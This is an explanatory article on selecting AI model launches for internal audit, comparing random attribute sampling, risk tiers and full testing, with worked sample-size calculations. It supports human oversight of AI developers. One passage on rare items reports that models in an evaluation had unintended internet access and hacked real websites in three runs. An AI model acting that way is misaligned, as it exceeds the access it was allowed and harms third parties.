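# Choosing Which AI Model Launches to Audit: Random Sampling, Risk Tiers, Judgment and Full Testing

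## Launch controls and the three ways of choosing launches to test

Internal auditors who check whether an AI company's safety procedures work have to decide which of its model launches to examine. A launch is the moment the company makes a new or changed model available to the public, to some customers or only to its own staff. A launch control is a step the company requires before or at a launch, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities or getting a senior employee's written approval. A deviation is a launch for which staff did not carry out the control as prescribed.

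Auditors seldom have time to examine every launch in depth. They can test a random sample and use the share with deviations to estimate how often the control failed across all launches. Or they can test the few launches of the company's most capable models, where a skipped step could do the most harm, though this limits or rules out such an estimate. Financial auditors face the same choice with invoices and payments, and most of the vocabulary comes from their field.

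### What internal auditors test

The *Glossary Comparison* (2024) from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, defines internal auditing as an independent and objective service that gives an organisation assurance and advice about its governance, risk management and controls. A control is any action that management, the board or anyone else takes to manage risk and make the organisation likelier to reach its goals. Independence depends heavily on the auditors answering to the board and staying separate from the managers whose work they examine. The IIA's page for its *State of the Standards Survey* lists this independent position among the conditions for effective work. At an AI developer, it gives the auditors a different job from the safety team, which assesses whether a model is dangerous. The auditors check whether the safety team did what the company's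 rules required before the model was launched, and whether those rules were good enough.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the choices a company faces in setting up internal audit. Auditors can examine the model itself, surrounding systems such as access controls and monitoring, or governance, meaning who decides on a release and who can stop it. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. They treat a yearly audit of high-risk areas as the professional baseline and suggest more frequent checks where capabilities move fast. They also consider how much sensitive material auditors should see, from organisation charts to model weights (a model's trained parameters). The paper is partly motivated by the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which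 signatories assign responsibility for assessing their systemic-risk processes and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

Auditors can test a control's design or its operation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, covers both in *AS 2201*, its standard on auditing internal control. In a test of design, the auditor asks whether the control would achieve its purpose if competent people with the right authority ran it as prescribed. In a test of operation, the auditor asks whether people did run it that way, and whether they had that authority and competence. Suppose a company lets the team that built a model approve its release. That control could operate at every launch and still fail on design, because the people giving approval have a stake in the answer. If staff instead skipped a sound, independent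 approval twice, the control would fail on operation.

Auditors can ordinarily test a control's design with a walkthrough, in which they follow one case through the whole process. Whether the control operated depends on what happened at each launch, and auditors can learn little about the other launches from one. The choice of launches therefore matters mostly for tests of operation.

The PCAOB also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching the control in action, inspecting documents, and redoing the control. Asking staff is never enough on its own. An auditor who arrives months after a launch cannot watch the approval meeting, so testing past launches depends on documents and whatever the auditor can redo.

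### Three launch controls and the evidence they leave

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help someone do things like build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. It produces a report with scores, logs of the test runs, their dates and an identifier for the model version tested. The auditor records a deviation if the report is missing, if the tests ran only after the launch, or if the evaluators left out a subject that the company's procedure requires. The quality of an evaluation is harder to check. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to confirm that the evaluators used rigorous elicitation, meaning a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do. If the procedure prescribes an elicitation method, skipping it is a deviation. If it doesn't, weak elicitation is a design flaw, and an auditor who checks only that a report exists will miss it no matter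 how many launches the test covers.

A safety sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or committee that the launch may go ahead. The evidence is the dated approval, the meeting minutes and any written objections. Auditors compare the approval date with the launch date and check that the approver is on the list of people authorized to sign off. They also check whether the approval had conditions. If it depended on a fix that nobody had made by launch day, it is a deviation, even though the signature is valid.

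The remaining control is a version check, in which engineers confirm that the model they are about to release is the one the evaluators tested. They usually do this by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the file they are calculated from changes. The evidence is the pair of hashes and a log of the comparison. A missing comparison is a deviation, and so is a mismatch that did not stop the launch. This is the easiest of the three controls for an auditor to redo, because comparing the recorded hashes takes only a short script. Recalculating them requires access to the model weights, which are the company's most sensitive files.

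The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without operating perfectly every time. Auditors who find a deviation should reconsider how risky the control is and how much more evidence they need.

### All items, specific items and audit sampling

None of this establishes which launches auditors should test. Gomez and colleagues rank the areas an audit could cover by risk, with cyber misuse and weapons development near the top of their illustrative register, but they do not discuss how to select launches within an area. One of their example tests is to determine whether any deployment went ahead despite documented, unresolved safety concerns. Taken literally, that means reading the records of every deployment, and they do not consider what conclusions a smaller selection would support. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety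 Frameworks*, pose six practical questions about outside reviews, including who should conduct a review, what information the reviewer should use and when the review should happen, but none about which launches to test.

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the financial auditing standard on audit evidence, lists three ways to select items for testing: selecting all items, selecting specific items, and audit sampling (paragraphs .22 to .28).

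Selecting all items means testing the entire population or one whole stratum (subgroup) within it. PCAOB gives three examples of when this might be appropriate: the population is a small number of large items, the risk is significant and testing fewer items would not give enough evidence, or the auditor can automate the test. For example, a script could compare recorded hashes for every launch in a year with almost no extra work per launch.

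Selecting specific items means testing all the items that share a chosen characteristic, such as being unusual, suspicious or especially prone to risk, or having a history of error. Auditors may also pick items to learn how the business works. An auditor might test every launch run by a team with earlier deviations, or every launch that went out in the week of a competitor's announcement. The auditor learns about those launches, but cannot project the result to the others.

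Audit sampling means testing fewer than all the items in order to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. An auditor who tests five launches to judge how often the control fails across the year is sampling, although five may be far too few to support the conclusion. Examining five launches without using them to evaluate the whole is not audit sampling.

The three ways of choosing launches can overlap. Testing every launch of a top-capability model counts as examining a whole stratum, but it also fits the description of selecting all items with a specified characteristic. Either way, the auditor knows what happened at those launches and has tested none of the others. The PCAOB lets auditors combine these methods within one audit, and the choice depends on the test, the items and the evidence the auditor needs.

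The PCAOB wrote these rules for audits of companies' accounts. They do not bind internal auditors at an AI developer, who borrow them because their own rulebook has less on the subject. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) advise auditors to consider whether to test a complete population or a representative sample, and to make any sample as representative as they can. The work plan should record the sampling method, the population, the sample size and whether the results can be generalized to the population. This guidance is listed under considerations for implementation and is not binding.

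An accountant can examine every invoice above a certain amount and report what share of the total value the test covered. This part of the financial scheme does not carry over to AI launches, because a launch has no recorded value. Somebody has to judge how much harm each launch could do, and an auditor who has tested the riskiest ones cannot say that the test covered 80 per cent of the risk without first devising a way to measure it.

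The number of launches tested also affects how firmly auditors can word their conclusion. Auditors give reasonable assurance when they have enough relevant and reliable evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely. They give limited assurance, which is weaker, when they have done less work or could not see all the evidence.

### A year of launches

Google's release notes for its Gemini API, the service through which software developers use the company's models, show what a real population of launches looks like. They list 52 new or changed model versions on 34 dates between 17 April 2025 and 15 April 2026. Five were versions of Pro, Google's most capable general-purpose line, and nine were cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite models. Ten generated images, seven generated video, and thirteen handled speech or music. The other eight were embedding models (which turn text and other material into numbers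 for searching), robotics models, a model for operating a computer, and the Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download. Three of the five Pro versions came out within six weeks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from preview to stable release, and an auditor could reasonably count them as three launches or one.

Anthropic's *Release notes* for its Claude apps give a much shorter list, with twelve dated model launches between 24 November 2025 and 7 October 2026. A public list like this can mislead an auditor. In mid-November it had no entry for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced on 9 November. An entry for 1 September covers two models, but Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Fable 5.1 as generally available and Mythos 5.1 as open only to participants in the Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic also suspended access to two models in June and began restoring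 it on 1 July. Before counting launches, auditors must decide whether the return of an unchanged model is one.

Public notes are also unlikely to include launches to a company's own staff, so auditors need the company's internal list. The PCAOB expects auditors who rely on such a list to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls that keep it accurate and complete. This matters for every selection method, because none can pick a launch that is missing from the list.

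To compare the methods on equal terms, take an invented developer that made 60 launches in a year. Its list is complete and includes launches to staff. The launches fall into three risk tiers, groups that carry similar risk:

| Risk tier | Launches | Share of all launches | Typical launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 4 | 7% | A model at or near the developer's highest capability |
| Substantial update | 12 | 20% | An existing model with a marked gain in ability |
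| Minor | 44 | 73% | A small revision, a cheaper variant or a narrow-purpose model |
| Total | 60 | 100% | |

The developer requires all three controls at every launch, so each control should have operated 60 times, and those 60 occasions are the population for any test of it. (A company that ran dangerous-capability evaluations only on its stronger models would have a smaller population for that control.)

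In their illustrative audit plan, Gomez and colleagues give 100 days to a single engagement on evaluations of cyber capability. If the auditors divided that time evenly among 60 launches, they would have less than two days for each, even before setting aside time for planning and reporting. That is perhaps enough to find each report and check its date and scope. If they examined only the four frontier launches, they would have 25 days for each and might be able to rerun parts of the evaluation, but the other 56 launches would go unexamined.

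## How attribute sampling supports a conclusion about the error rate

Auditors can draw a conclusion about all 60 launches by examining only some of them, provided they choose those launches at random. The usual method is attribute sampling. The auditors test a yes-or-no property of each selected launch, such as whether someone signed it off before release, and use probability theory to work out how often the control could have failed over the whole year. They might report, at 95 per cent confidence, that the sign-off failed at no more than two of the 60 launches. The remaining risk, called sampling risk, is that the sample leads to a different conclusion from testing every launch.

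The steps below follow *Audit Sampling* (1992), an early edition of a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Most large audit firms still base their sampling on later editions.

### Defining the population and the deviation

Auditors can project a sample's result only to the population they sampled. The AICPA illustrates this with a control meant to ensure that a company bills every shipment. An auditor who samples bills will never find an unbilled shipment, and should sample shipments instead. In the same way, an auditor who picks launches from the evaluation team's folder of reports will never pick one that skipped evaluation. The auditor has to draw from a source that records launches whether or not they were evaluated, such as the engineers' deployment logs.

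The auditor also has to decide what counts as one item. If a company releases two models on the same day and its rules require an evaluation of each, the model version is a better unit than the release date, because the company may have done only one of the evaluations.

A deviation should be defined so that two auditors would identify it in the same records. The AICPA accepts "a paid invoice that has not been stamped 'Paid'" but rejects "lack of effective cancellation", because the company's procedure requires a stamp and doesn't mention effectiveness. For a launch, "no evaluation report dated before release" is specific enough, but "an inadequate evaluation" isn't unless the procedure defines an adequate one. Its guide lets financial auditors overlook missing steps that they consider unnecessary, such as three of four required approvals. Internal auditors who report on whether staff followed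 the company's own rules have little reason to overlook them.

The auditor can test all three controls on one random sample of launches, but needs to count deviations and reach a conclusion for each control separately.

### Setting the tolerable rate and the confidence level

Before choosing a sample size, the auditor sets the tolerable deviation rate, which is the highest failure rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, a rate of 5 per cent or less may be reasonable when the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and will run no other tests of it. If the auditor plans to rely on it less, or has other evidence, 10 per cent or more may be reasonable. For the invented developer, 5 per cent is three launches.

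These figures come from accounting. The PCAOB reasons that a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, so errors in the accounts should be rarer than deviations from the control. A model launched without sign-off may likewise be safe. But a skipped sign-off counts the same toward the deviation rate whether the model is a minor revision or a frontier model, and an auditor should keep that in mind when borrowing a tolerable rate from accounting.

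The confidence level expresses how much sampling risk the auditor accepts. A risk of 5 per cent corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, and the PCAOB mentions 5 to 10 per cent as a risk an auditor might accept when testing controls. At 95 per cent confidence, if the control failed at the tolerable rate, no more than one random sample in 20 would pass. Auditors often misread the figure as a 95 per cent probability that the control's error rate is acceptable.

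The opposite mistake is to reject a control that works well enough. The PCAOB treats this as a matter of efficiency, since the auditor will usually do more work and discover the mistake. Relying on a control that fails too often is worse, because nothing prompts the auditor to look again. Auditors therefore start from that risk when they set sample sizes.

### Computing the sample size

Suppose the control failed at a share p of a very long list of launches. A launch picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n launches picked at random are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be at most 5 per cent when p equals the tolerable rate, so that a control this bad would rarely produce a clean sample:

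(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

With a tolerable rate of 5 per cent, this becomes 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 launches. If all 59 are clean, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the control failed less than 5 per cent of the time. The required number depends heavily on the tolerable rate, and in the AICPA tables it is 149 items for a rate of 2 per cent and 29 for 10 per cent.

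In an example in paragraph .41 of *AS 2315*, the tolerable rate is 5 per cent and a sample of 60 items has no deviations. The PCAOB allows the auditor to conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low, because the chance of drawing 60 clean items from a population with a 5 per cent deviation rate is 4.6 per cent. The standard does not present 60 as a required sample size, and it would not work as one, because a company with 60 launches a year would have to test them all.

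A plan for zero deviations fails as soon as the auditor finds one. An auditor who wants to allow for one needs a larger sample, because one deviation is easier to get by luck than none. The general formula for the chance of exactly i deviations among n items is the binomial formula, C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The auditor adds the chances of no deviation and of one deviation, and needs:

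(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

At p = 5 per cent, the smallest n that allows one deviation is 93, which is 34 more than if none is allowed. With 93 items, the chance of no deviation is about 0.85 per cent and the chance of exactly one is about 4.15 per cent, for a total just under 5 per cent. The AICPA tables also give 93 for an expected deviation rate of about 1 per cent, and 361 for an expected rate of 3 per cent. According to the guide, a sample that large may not be worth the cost.

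An auditor who tests 59 items, and 34 more only if one deviation turns up, has two chances to pass a bad control. If the control fails 5 per cent of the time and the auditor accepts it when the extra items are clean, the risk of passing it is about 7.5 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent. Two of the six large firms that Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015) allowed something like this, doubling the sample after a deviation and accepting the control if the extra items were clean. Sequential plans can avoid the extra risk if the auditor sets the size of each step in advance to keep the total risk at the intended level.

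### Selecting and testing the launches

In simple random selection, the auditor numbers the launches and lets a computer draw the numbers. Every launch has the same chance of selection, and so does every combination of launches. Taking every tenth item from a random starting point also gives each item an equal chance, but not every combination of items. The AICPA describes a payroll that lists construction workers in teams of ten, each with its crew leader in the same place. A sample of every tenth name would contain only crew leaders or none at all. A launch list has a similar pattern if a company always releases a flagship model followed by its cheaper variants.

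Haphazard selection, in which auditors pick items without any deliberate pattern, does not support a probability calculation, because nobody knows what chance each item had of being picked. It is still common. Five of the six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues permitted it, and only one of them said it required a larger sample when auditors used it. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, found in its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023) that some audit teams had recorded their selection as random when it was haphazard. An auditor choosing launches this way would probably pick too many that had been in the news.

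The auditor then applies the same test to every selected launch. If engineers deleted the log of a version check and nothing else shows that they did the check, the auditor should ordinarily count a deviation, under the PCAOB rule for items that auditors cannot test. Replacing that launch with one that is easier to test would bias the result, since missing records and missing controls may well occur together. The auditor may replace a selected item that turns out not to belong on the list, such as a planned launch that the company cancelled, as long as the auditor confirms the cancellation.

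Auditors should also ask why each deviation happened. A forgotten signature and a manager's decision to go around the approval committee count equally in the calculation, but the PCAOB expects the deliberate one to prompt a broader look. The AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017) cautions that an error from one unusual circumstance may point to other unusual errors elsewhere in the population, so auditors should be wary of leaving a deviation out of the count because staff describe it as a freak event.

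### Computing the upper limit

The deviation rate in the sample is the best estimate of the rate in the population. One deviation in 60 items gives an estimate of 1.7 per cent. The population rate could easily be higher, because a sample can contain few deviations by chance. The auditor therefore also calculates an upper limit, the highest deviation rate that is still reasonably consistent with the sample. At 95 per cent confidence, this is the population rate at which a sample of 60 would have a 5 per cent chance of containing one deviation or none.

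If a sample of n items contains no deviations, the auditor finds the upper limit on the deviation rate, p, at 95 per cent confidence by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 25 items, the limit is 11.3 per cent. At 90 per cent confidence, 0.10 replaces 0.05 and the limit is 8.8 per cent. So an auditor who finds no deviations in 25 items can conclude only that the control failed less than about 8.8 per cent of the time, and must accept a 10 per cent risk in doing so.

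When a sample contains deviations, auditors usually look up the upper limit on the deviation rate in a table. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces AICPA figures, gives 4.9 per cent for no deviations in 60 items, 7.7 per cent for one and 10.2 per cent for two. In the PCAOB example, two or more deviations in 60 may make the sampling risk unacceptably high, but the example does not cover one deviation. At 95 per cent confidence, one deviation in 60 is too many for a tolerable rate of 5 per cent.

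The limit covers sampling risk only, and does not allow for mistakes in the test itself.

### When the list has only 60 launches

The calculations so far treat the list as very long. On a short one, each clean launch the auditor removes leaves fewer launches where deviations could be, and the remaining uncertainty shrinks faster. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric formula, which George (2024), in *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited*, sets out for samples drawn without replacement from a fixed population of yes-or-no items. If N launches include M deviations, the chance that a random sample of n contains exactly i of them is:

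C(M, i) × C(N − M, n − i) ÷ C(N, n)

The bottom line counts all the samples the auditor could have drawn, and the top line counts those with exactly i deviations.

Suppose three of the 60 launches had deviations, which is 5 per cent. The chance that a sample of n misses all three simplifies to:

(60 − n)(59 − n)(58 − n) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58)

If three of the 60 launches deviate, the chance that a random sample contains none of them is 5.2 per cent for a sample of 37 and 4.5 per cent for a sample of 38. The auditor therefore needs 38 launches without a deviation to rule out three or more deviations at 95 per cent confidence. That is fewer than the 59 needed for a very long list, but still almost two-thirds of the year's launches. With the 100 days from the earlier example, each sampled launch would get 2.6 days, compared with 1.7 if the auditor tested all 60.

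The exact wording of the claim matters more when the list of launches is short. An auditor who needs to rule out only four or more deviations on the list can stop after testing 31 launches and finding none. An auditor who wants to rule out three or more, while allowing for one deviation in the sample, needs to test 52. The table shows what a sample with no deviations establishes at 95 per cent confidence.

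| Launches tested, all clean | Most deviations the auditor cannot rule out among the 60 | Upper limit on the rate for a very long list |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 (50%) | 52.7% |
| 10 | 14 (23%) | 25.9% |
| 25 | 5 (8%) | 11.3% |
| 38 | 2 (3%) | 7.6% |
| 47 | 1 (2%) | 6.2% |
| 57 | 0 | 5.1% |

To claim that the control never failed, the auditor has to test 57 of the 60 launches, and might as well test the other three. Sampling generally saves little work when the population is small. In the AICPA tables, a plan that needs 93 items from a very large population still needs 64 from a population of 100 and 45 from a population of 50.

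### What makes the projection valid

Every launch the conclusion covers must have had a known chance of selection greater than zero. The chances can differ, but unequal chances require a different calculation. If the auditors leave out launches to the company's own staff because the records are poor, the error rate they report applies only to the other launches.

The tested property must also mean the same thing for each launch. Suppose the company rewrote its evaluation procedure in June. "Carried out as prescribed" would then describe one thing in March and another in September, and a single error rate would combine the two. The auditor can accept that if the question is whether staff followed the procedure in force at the time, or can treat the two periods as separate populations. Separate populations need separate samples, which adds a lot of testing when the whole year has only 60 launches.

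The auditor's requests can also distort the results. One assumption in survey statistics is that questioning one unit does not change another's answer. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort, 2025) illustrates this with a researcher who surveys three of ten historical rebel groups in Colombia about their membership. The number a group reports should not depend on which other groups the researcher surveyed, or in what order. An auditor who asks for sign-off records one launch at a time may break this assumption, because staff who see the first request have time to complete the paperwork for the rest. Copying the records for all 60 launches before announcing the selection would prevent this.

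The listed conditions do not include independence between launches. This may seem odd, because textbooks often explain the binomial formula with coin tosses, where one toss has no effect on the next. Launches share staff and deadlines, so one hectic week could produce three skipped sign-offs.

In attribute sampling, only the selection of launches is random. By the time of the audit, each launch either had a deviation or did not, even though the auditor does not yet know which. Aronow and colleagues call this approach design-based inference, because the probabilities come from the sampling design. In the hypergeometric calculation, 4.5 per cent of all possible samples of 38 launches miss any given three. That percentage is the same whether those three launches happened months apart or on the same afternoon for the same reason.

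Independence matters when the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about launches that are not on the list, such as next year's. The auditor then needs a model of the process that produces deviations, and random selection from this year's list cannot supply one. Finding no deviations in 60 launches would not by itself show that the control will hold next year, when the company may have new staff or a tighter schedule.

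Clustering also matters if the auditor selects launches in groups. An auditor who picks three weeks at random and tests every launch in them has made only three random choices, however many launches those weeks contain, so the formulas above don't apply.

### Sample sizes in audit practice

Audit firms use much smaller samples than 59 for most controls. The FRC compared the methods of seven firms: PwC, Deloitte, KPMG, EY, Mazars, BDO and Grant Thornton. For a control that operates many times a day, their sample sizes ranged from 10 to 60 when they planned for no deviations, and the firms seldom used either extreme. Two firms let their teams plan for one deviation, which raises the sample from 25 items to 40. The larger sample keeps the assurance nearly the same, because at 90 per cent confidence the upper limit on the deviation rate is 8.8 per cent for 25 items with no deviations and 9.4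 per cent for 40 items with one. These sizes are consistent with the survey by Christensen and colleagues, in which most firms that gave figures planned for zero deviations, 90 to 95 per cent confidence and a tolerable rate between 5 and 10 per cent. Those settings require 22 to 59 items.

Sixty launches a year is closer to a weekly control, for which samples are even smaller. The seven firms' minimums for weekly controls ranged from 4 to 11 items. *Attribute Sampling* (2011), guidance from the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD OIG), suggests at least 10 items for a population of 50 to 99. As the table above shows, if an auditor tests 10 of the 60 launches and finds no deviations, there could still be up to 14 deviations among the 60, at 95 per cent confidence. If the auditor tests only four and finds none, there could be up to 30.

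Financial auditors can defend such small samples because the test of the control is only part of their evidence. They also test the transactions, and they test fewer of them when the control passes. An internal auditor at an AI developer who uses a sample of ten needs an equivalent to transaction testing, such as rerunning some of the evaluations. Without one, ten clean launches support little more than the conclusion that the control does not fail most of the time.

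## What random selection misses when a few launches carry most of the risk

Attribute sampling treats every launch alike, so a clean minor revision in the sample counts as much as a clean frontier launch. For the developer with 60 launches, the sample may contain no frontier launches, the deviation rate ignores how much harm a deviation could do, and the launches may not all have gone through the same control. A larger sample helps only with the first of these problems.

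### How often a sample of ten includes a frontier launch

Ten launches is the smallest sample that the HUD inspector general suggests for a population of this size. If the auditor picks ten at random, 50 of the 60 go untested. The chance that a particular frontier launch is among those 50 is 50/60. If it is, the chance that the next one is also untested is 49/59, and so on for all four:

50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58 × 47/57 = 0.472

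So 47 per cent of the possible samples contain no frontier launch. The chance that the sample contains all four is:

10/60 × 9/59 × 8/58 × 7/57 = 0.0004

That is about 0.04 per cent, or one sample in 2,300. The sample contains exactly one frontier launch 40 per cent of the time and exactly two 11 per cent of the time.

This does not mean the auditor drew a bad sample. Under the PCAOB standard on sampling, evaluating a sample concerns only how likely it is to contain a proportionate share of the deviations. When four of 60 launches are frontier launches, their proportionate share of a ten-launch sample is two-thirds of a launch.

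As the random sample grows, the auditor soon becomes unlikely to miss every launch in the frontier tier, but auditing all of them becomes likely only with a much larger sample.

| Launches tested | Chance of testing no frontier launch | Chance of testing all four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 0.04% |
| 25 | 11% | 3% |
| 38 | 1.5% | 15% |
| 51 | 0.03% | 51% |

The auditor has to test 51 of the 60 launches to have a better than even chance of covering all four frontier launches. The clean 38-launch sample from the earlier calculation still allows for two deviations among the untested launches. In 47 per cent of such samples, at least two frontier launches go untested, so both deviations could be among them. The auditor could then truthfully report a deviation rate of no more than 3 per cent even though half the frontier launches had skipped their evaluation.

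Simple random selection is wasteful here because it doesn't use the tier column in the launch list, even though the auditor knew beforehand which four launches mattered most. The PCAOB expects auditors to use what they know about where errors are likely, and considers sampling especially useful for the remaining items, about which they have no special knowledge.

Paragraph .21 of *AS 2315* tells the auditor to examine every item for which accepting some sampling risk is not justified, and to leave those items out of the sample. One example is an item that could by itself contain an error as large as the tolerable misstatement, the largest total error the auditor would accept. The paragraph covers tests of amounts in the accounts, so it applies to launch controls only by analogy. The analogy seems good to the extent that one skipped evaluation on a frontier launch would be enough for the auditor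 to report that the control had failed.

The standard's general reasoning for sampling also supports examining all four launches. Auditors may accept some uncertainty to save time and money, but they weigh those savings against the consequences of a wrong conclusion. Four launches are few enough to examine, and a wrong conclusion about them could have very serious consequences.

Some rare, serious items are harder to spot in advance. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report of the same name, that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three of those cases. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including any of the three. No list marked those runs as different, and the company found them only through a large retrospective review.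 By the same account, a random sample would have worked very well for finding the unintended internet access itself, since any run in it would have shown the open connection to an auditor who checked.

### The same deviation rate with very different amounts at stake

Even if an auditor tested all 60 launches, the deviation rate would not account for harm. To show how much this can matter, we can weight each launch by the harm it could do, using invented weights of 100 for a frontier launch, 5 for a substantial update and 0.1 for a minor one.

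| Risk tier | Launches | Weight per launch | Total weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 4 | 100 | 400 | 86% |
| Substantial update | 12 | 5 | 60 | 13% |
| Minor | 44 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 1% |
| Total | 60 | | 464.4 | 100% |

One deviation in 60 launches is a rate of 1.7 per cent, whether it happened at a minor launch or a frontier launch. At a minor launch it would affect 0.02 per cent of the total weight, and at a frontier launch 21.5 per cent, about a thousand times as much. An auditor who reports only the deviation rate gives readers no way to tell which of these happened.

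Forty-seven per cent of ten-launch samples include no frontier launch. These samples contain, on average, about 2.5 per cent of the weight, whereas the four frontier launches alone contain 86 per cent.

A company has no obvious way to find the real risk weight of each launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties on severe AI risks, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That sets a scale for severity, but a weight also depends on probability. OpenAI writes that it estimates severity and probability for cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control over a model. It is still in the early stages of an approach to harmful manipulation, and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

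The weight also depends on more than capability. The safety chapter of the EU's code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists both capability and reach among the characteristics that can raise systemic risk. A cheap variant with hundreds of millions of users might therefore need a weight far above 0.1.

A launch to the company's own staff might also deserve a high weight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, points out that a model can cause harm without reaching customers. Thezvi's commentary describes an Anthropic model that is for internal use only and is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

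Different weights can change the conclusion:

| Weight per launch (frontier, substantial, minor) | Frontier share | Substantial share | Minor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 5, 0.1 | 86% | 13% | 1% |
| 100, 10, 1 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| 10, 3, 1 | 33% | 30% | 37% |

In every row, the frontier tier's share of the weight is larger than its 7 per cent share of launches. But in the last row the four frontier launches do not carry most of the risk, and the minor launches together carry slightly more than they do. An auditor who argues that a few launches carry most of the risk has to defend weights similar to those in the first two rows.

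Harm weights can also hide problems that a plain count would show. Under the first set of weights, skipping the evaluation at all 44 minor launches adds up to 4.4, less than skipping it at one substantial update. But a company that ignored its own procedure 44 times has a serious discipline problem, and may well go on to skip the evaluation at frontier launches.

So the auditor needs to know more than the count or the weighted count. Paragraph .42 of *AS 2315* tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of a deviation and how it might relate to other parts of the audit. If staff skipped a frontier evaluation because they had put the model in the wrong tier, the auditor should doubt the tier list, including the tiers of launches outside the sample. If they skipped it because the testing team had no time that month, the auditor should look at the other launches from that month. The paragraph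 does not mention how important the affected item was, so the auditor has to add that. A finding that names the model, the date and the people who had access to it is more useful to a board than a rate.

### Launches that go through different controls

The developer requires a dangerous-capability evaluation at every launch, but what that evaluation involves may differ greatly between tiers. Published company policies already distinguish between releases in this way.

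Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It covers less significant releases in a report published every three to six months, in which it expects to analyse similar models together. In addition to a full risk assessment, OpenAI's governance framework has "lighter-touch" evaluations, which the release of an updated model may trigger. OpenAI also adjusts its safeguards to a model's capability and deployment.

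The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* allows lighter treatment of a model that a company classes as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The company must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the two that would materially increase the risk. The model must also score no higher than the earlier one on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires. When an auditor finds no outside evaluation for such a model, this is a deviation only if the company was wrong to class it that way.

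Some controls apply to very few launches. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for systems with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that one upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If Astra is the only such model in a year, the development-stage safeguards apply to a population of one, and the deviation rate can only be 0 or 100 per cent.

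Suppose the invented developer gives its four frontier launches a full evaluation with outside testers, and gives the other 56 a short benchmark comparison with an earlier model. Staff skip the full evaluation once and the comparison once. The pooled deviation rate is 2 in 60, or 3.3 per cent, which is within a tolerable rate of 5 per cent. But that rate describes neither control, because staff skip the full evaluation in 25 per cent of the launches that require it and the comparison in 1.8 per cent.

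Pooling the results from all launches would be misleading even if every launch could do equal harm, because the launches went through two procedures run by different people. A good record on the short comparison is weak evidence about the full evaluation, which is harder. The 56 short comparisons dilute the result for the full evaluation, and the company's pooled rate will look better the more minor models it releases.

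Differences in safeguards also make launches harder to compare. The PCAOB tells auditors to treat two or more controls as a single procedure if they affect the risk only in combination. For a frontier launch, that procedure might combine an evaluation, misuse filters and a safety sign-off, and a failure in any of them would count as a deviation for the whole procedure. A minor launch that needs only a comparison and a signature has fewer controls that could fail.

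The pooled rate measures how often staff followed whichever procedure applied. That may interest a manager who wants to know whether people take the rules seriously, but it should not reassure a board that asks whether the company evaluates its most dangerous models properly.

### What random selection does well

Despite these problems, random selection has the advantage of being unbiased, meaning that the average deviation rate over all possible samples equals the rate in the population. An auditor who tests only the four frontier launches and finds one deviation gets a rate of 25 per cent, which could be far from the rate for the other 56. The FRC warns that haphazard selection carries a greater risk of bias than random selection, and that errors projected from it are less likely to represent the whole population. After the FRC's review, all seven audit firms agreed to consider changing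 their guidance to make random selection clearly the preferred method.

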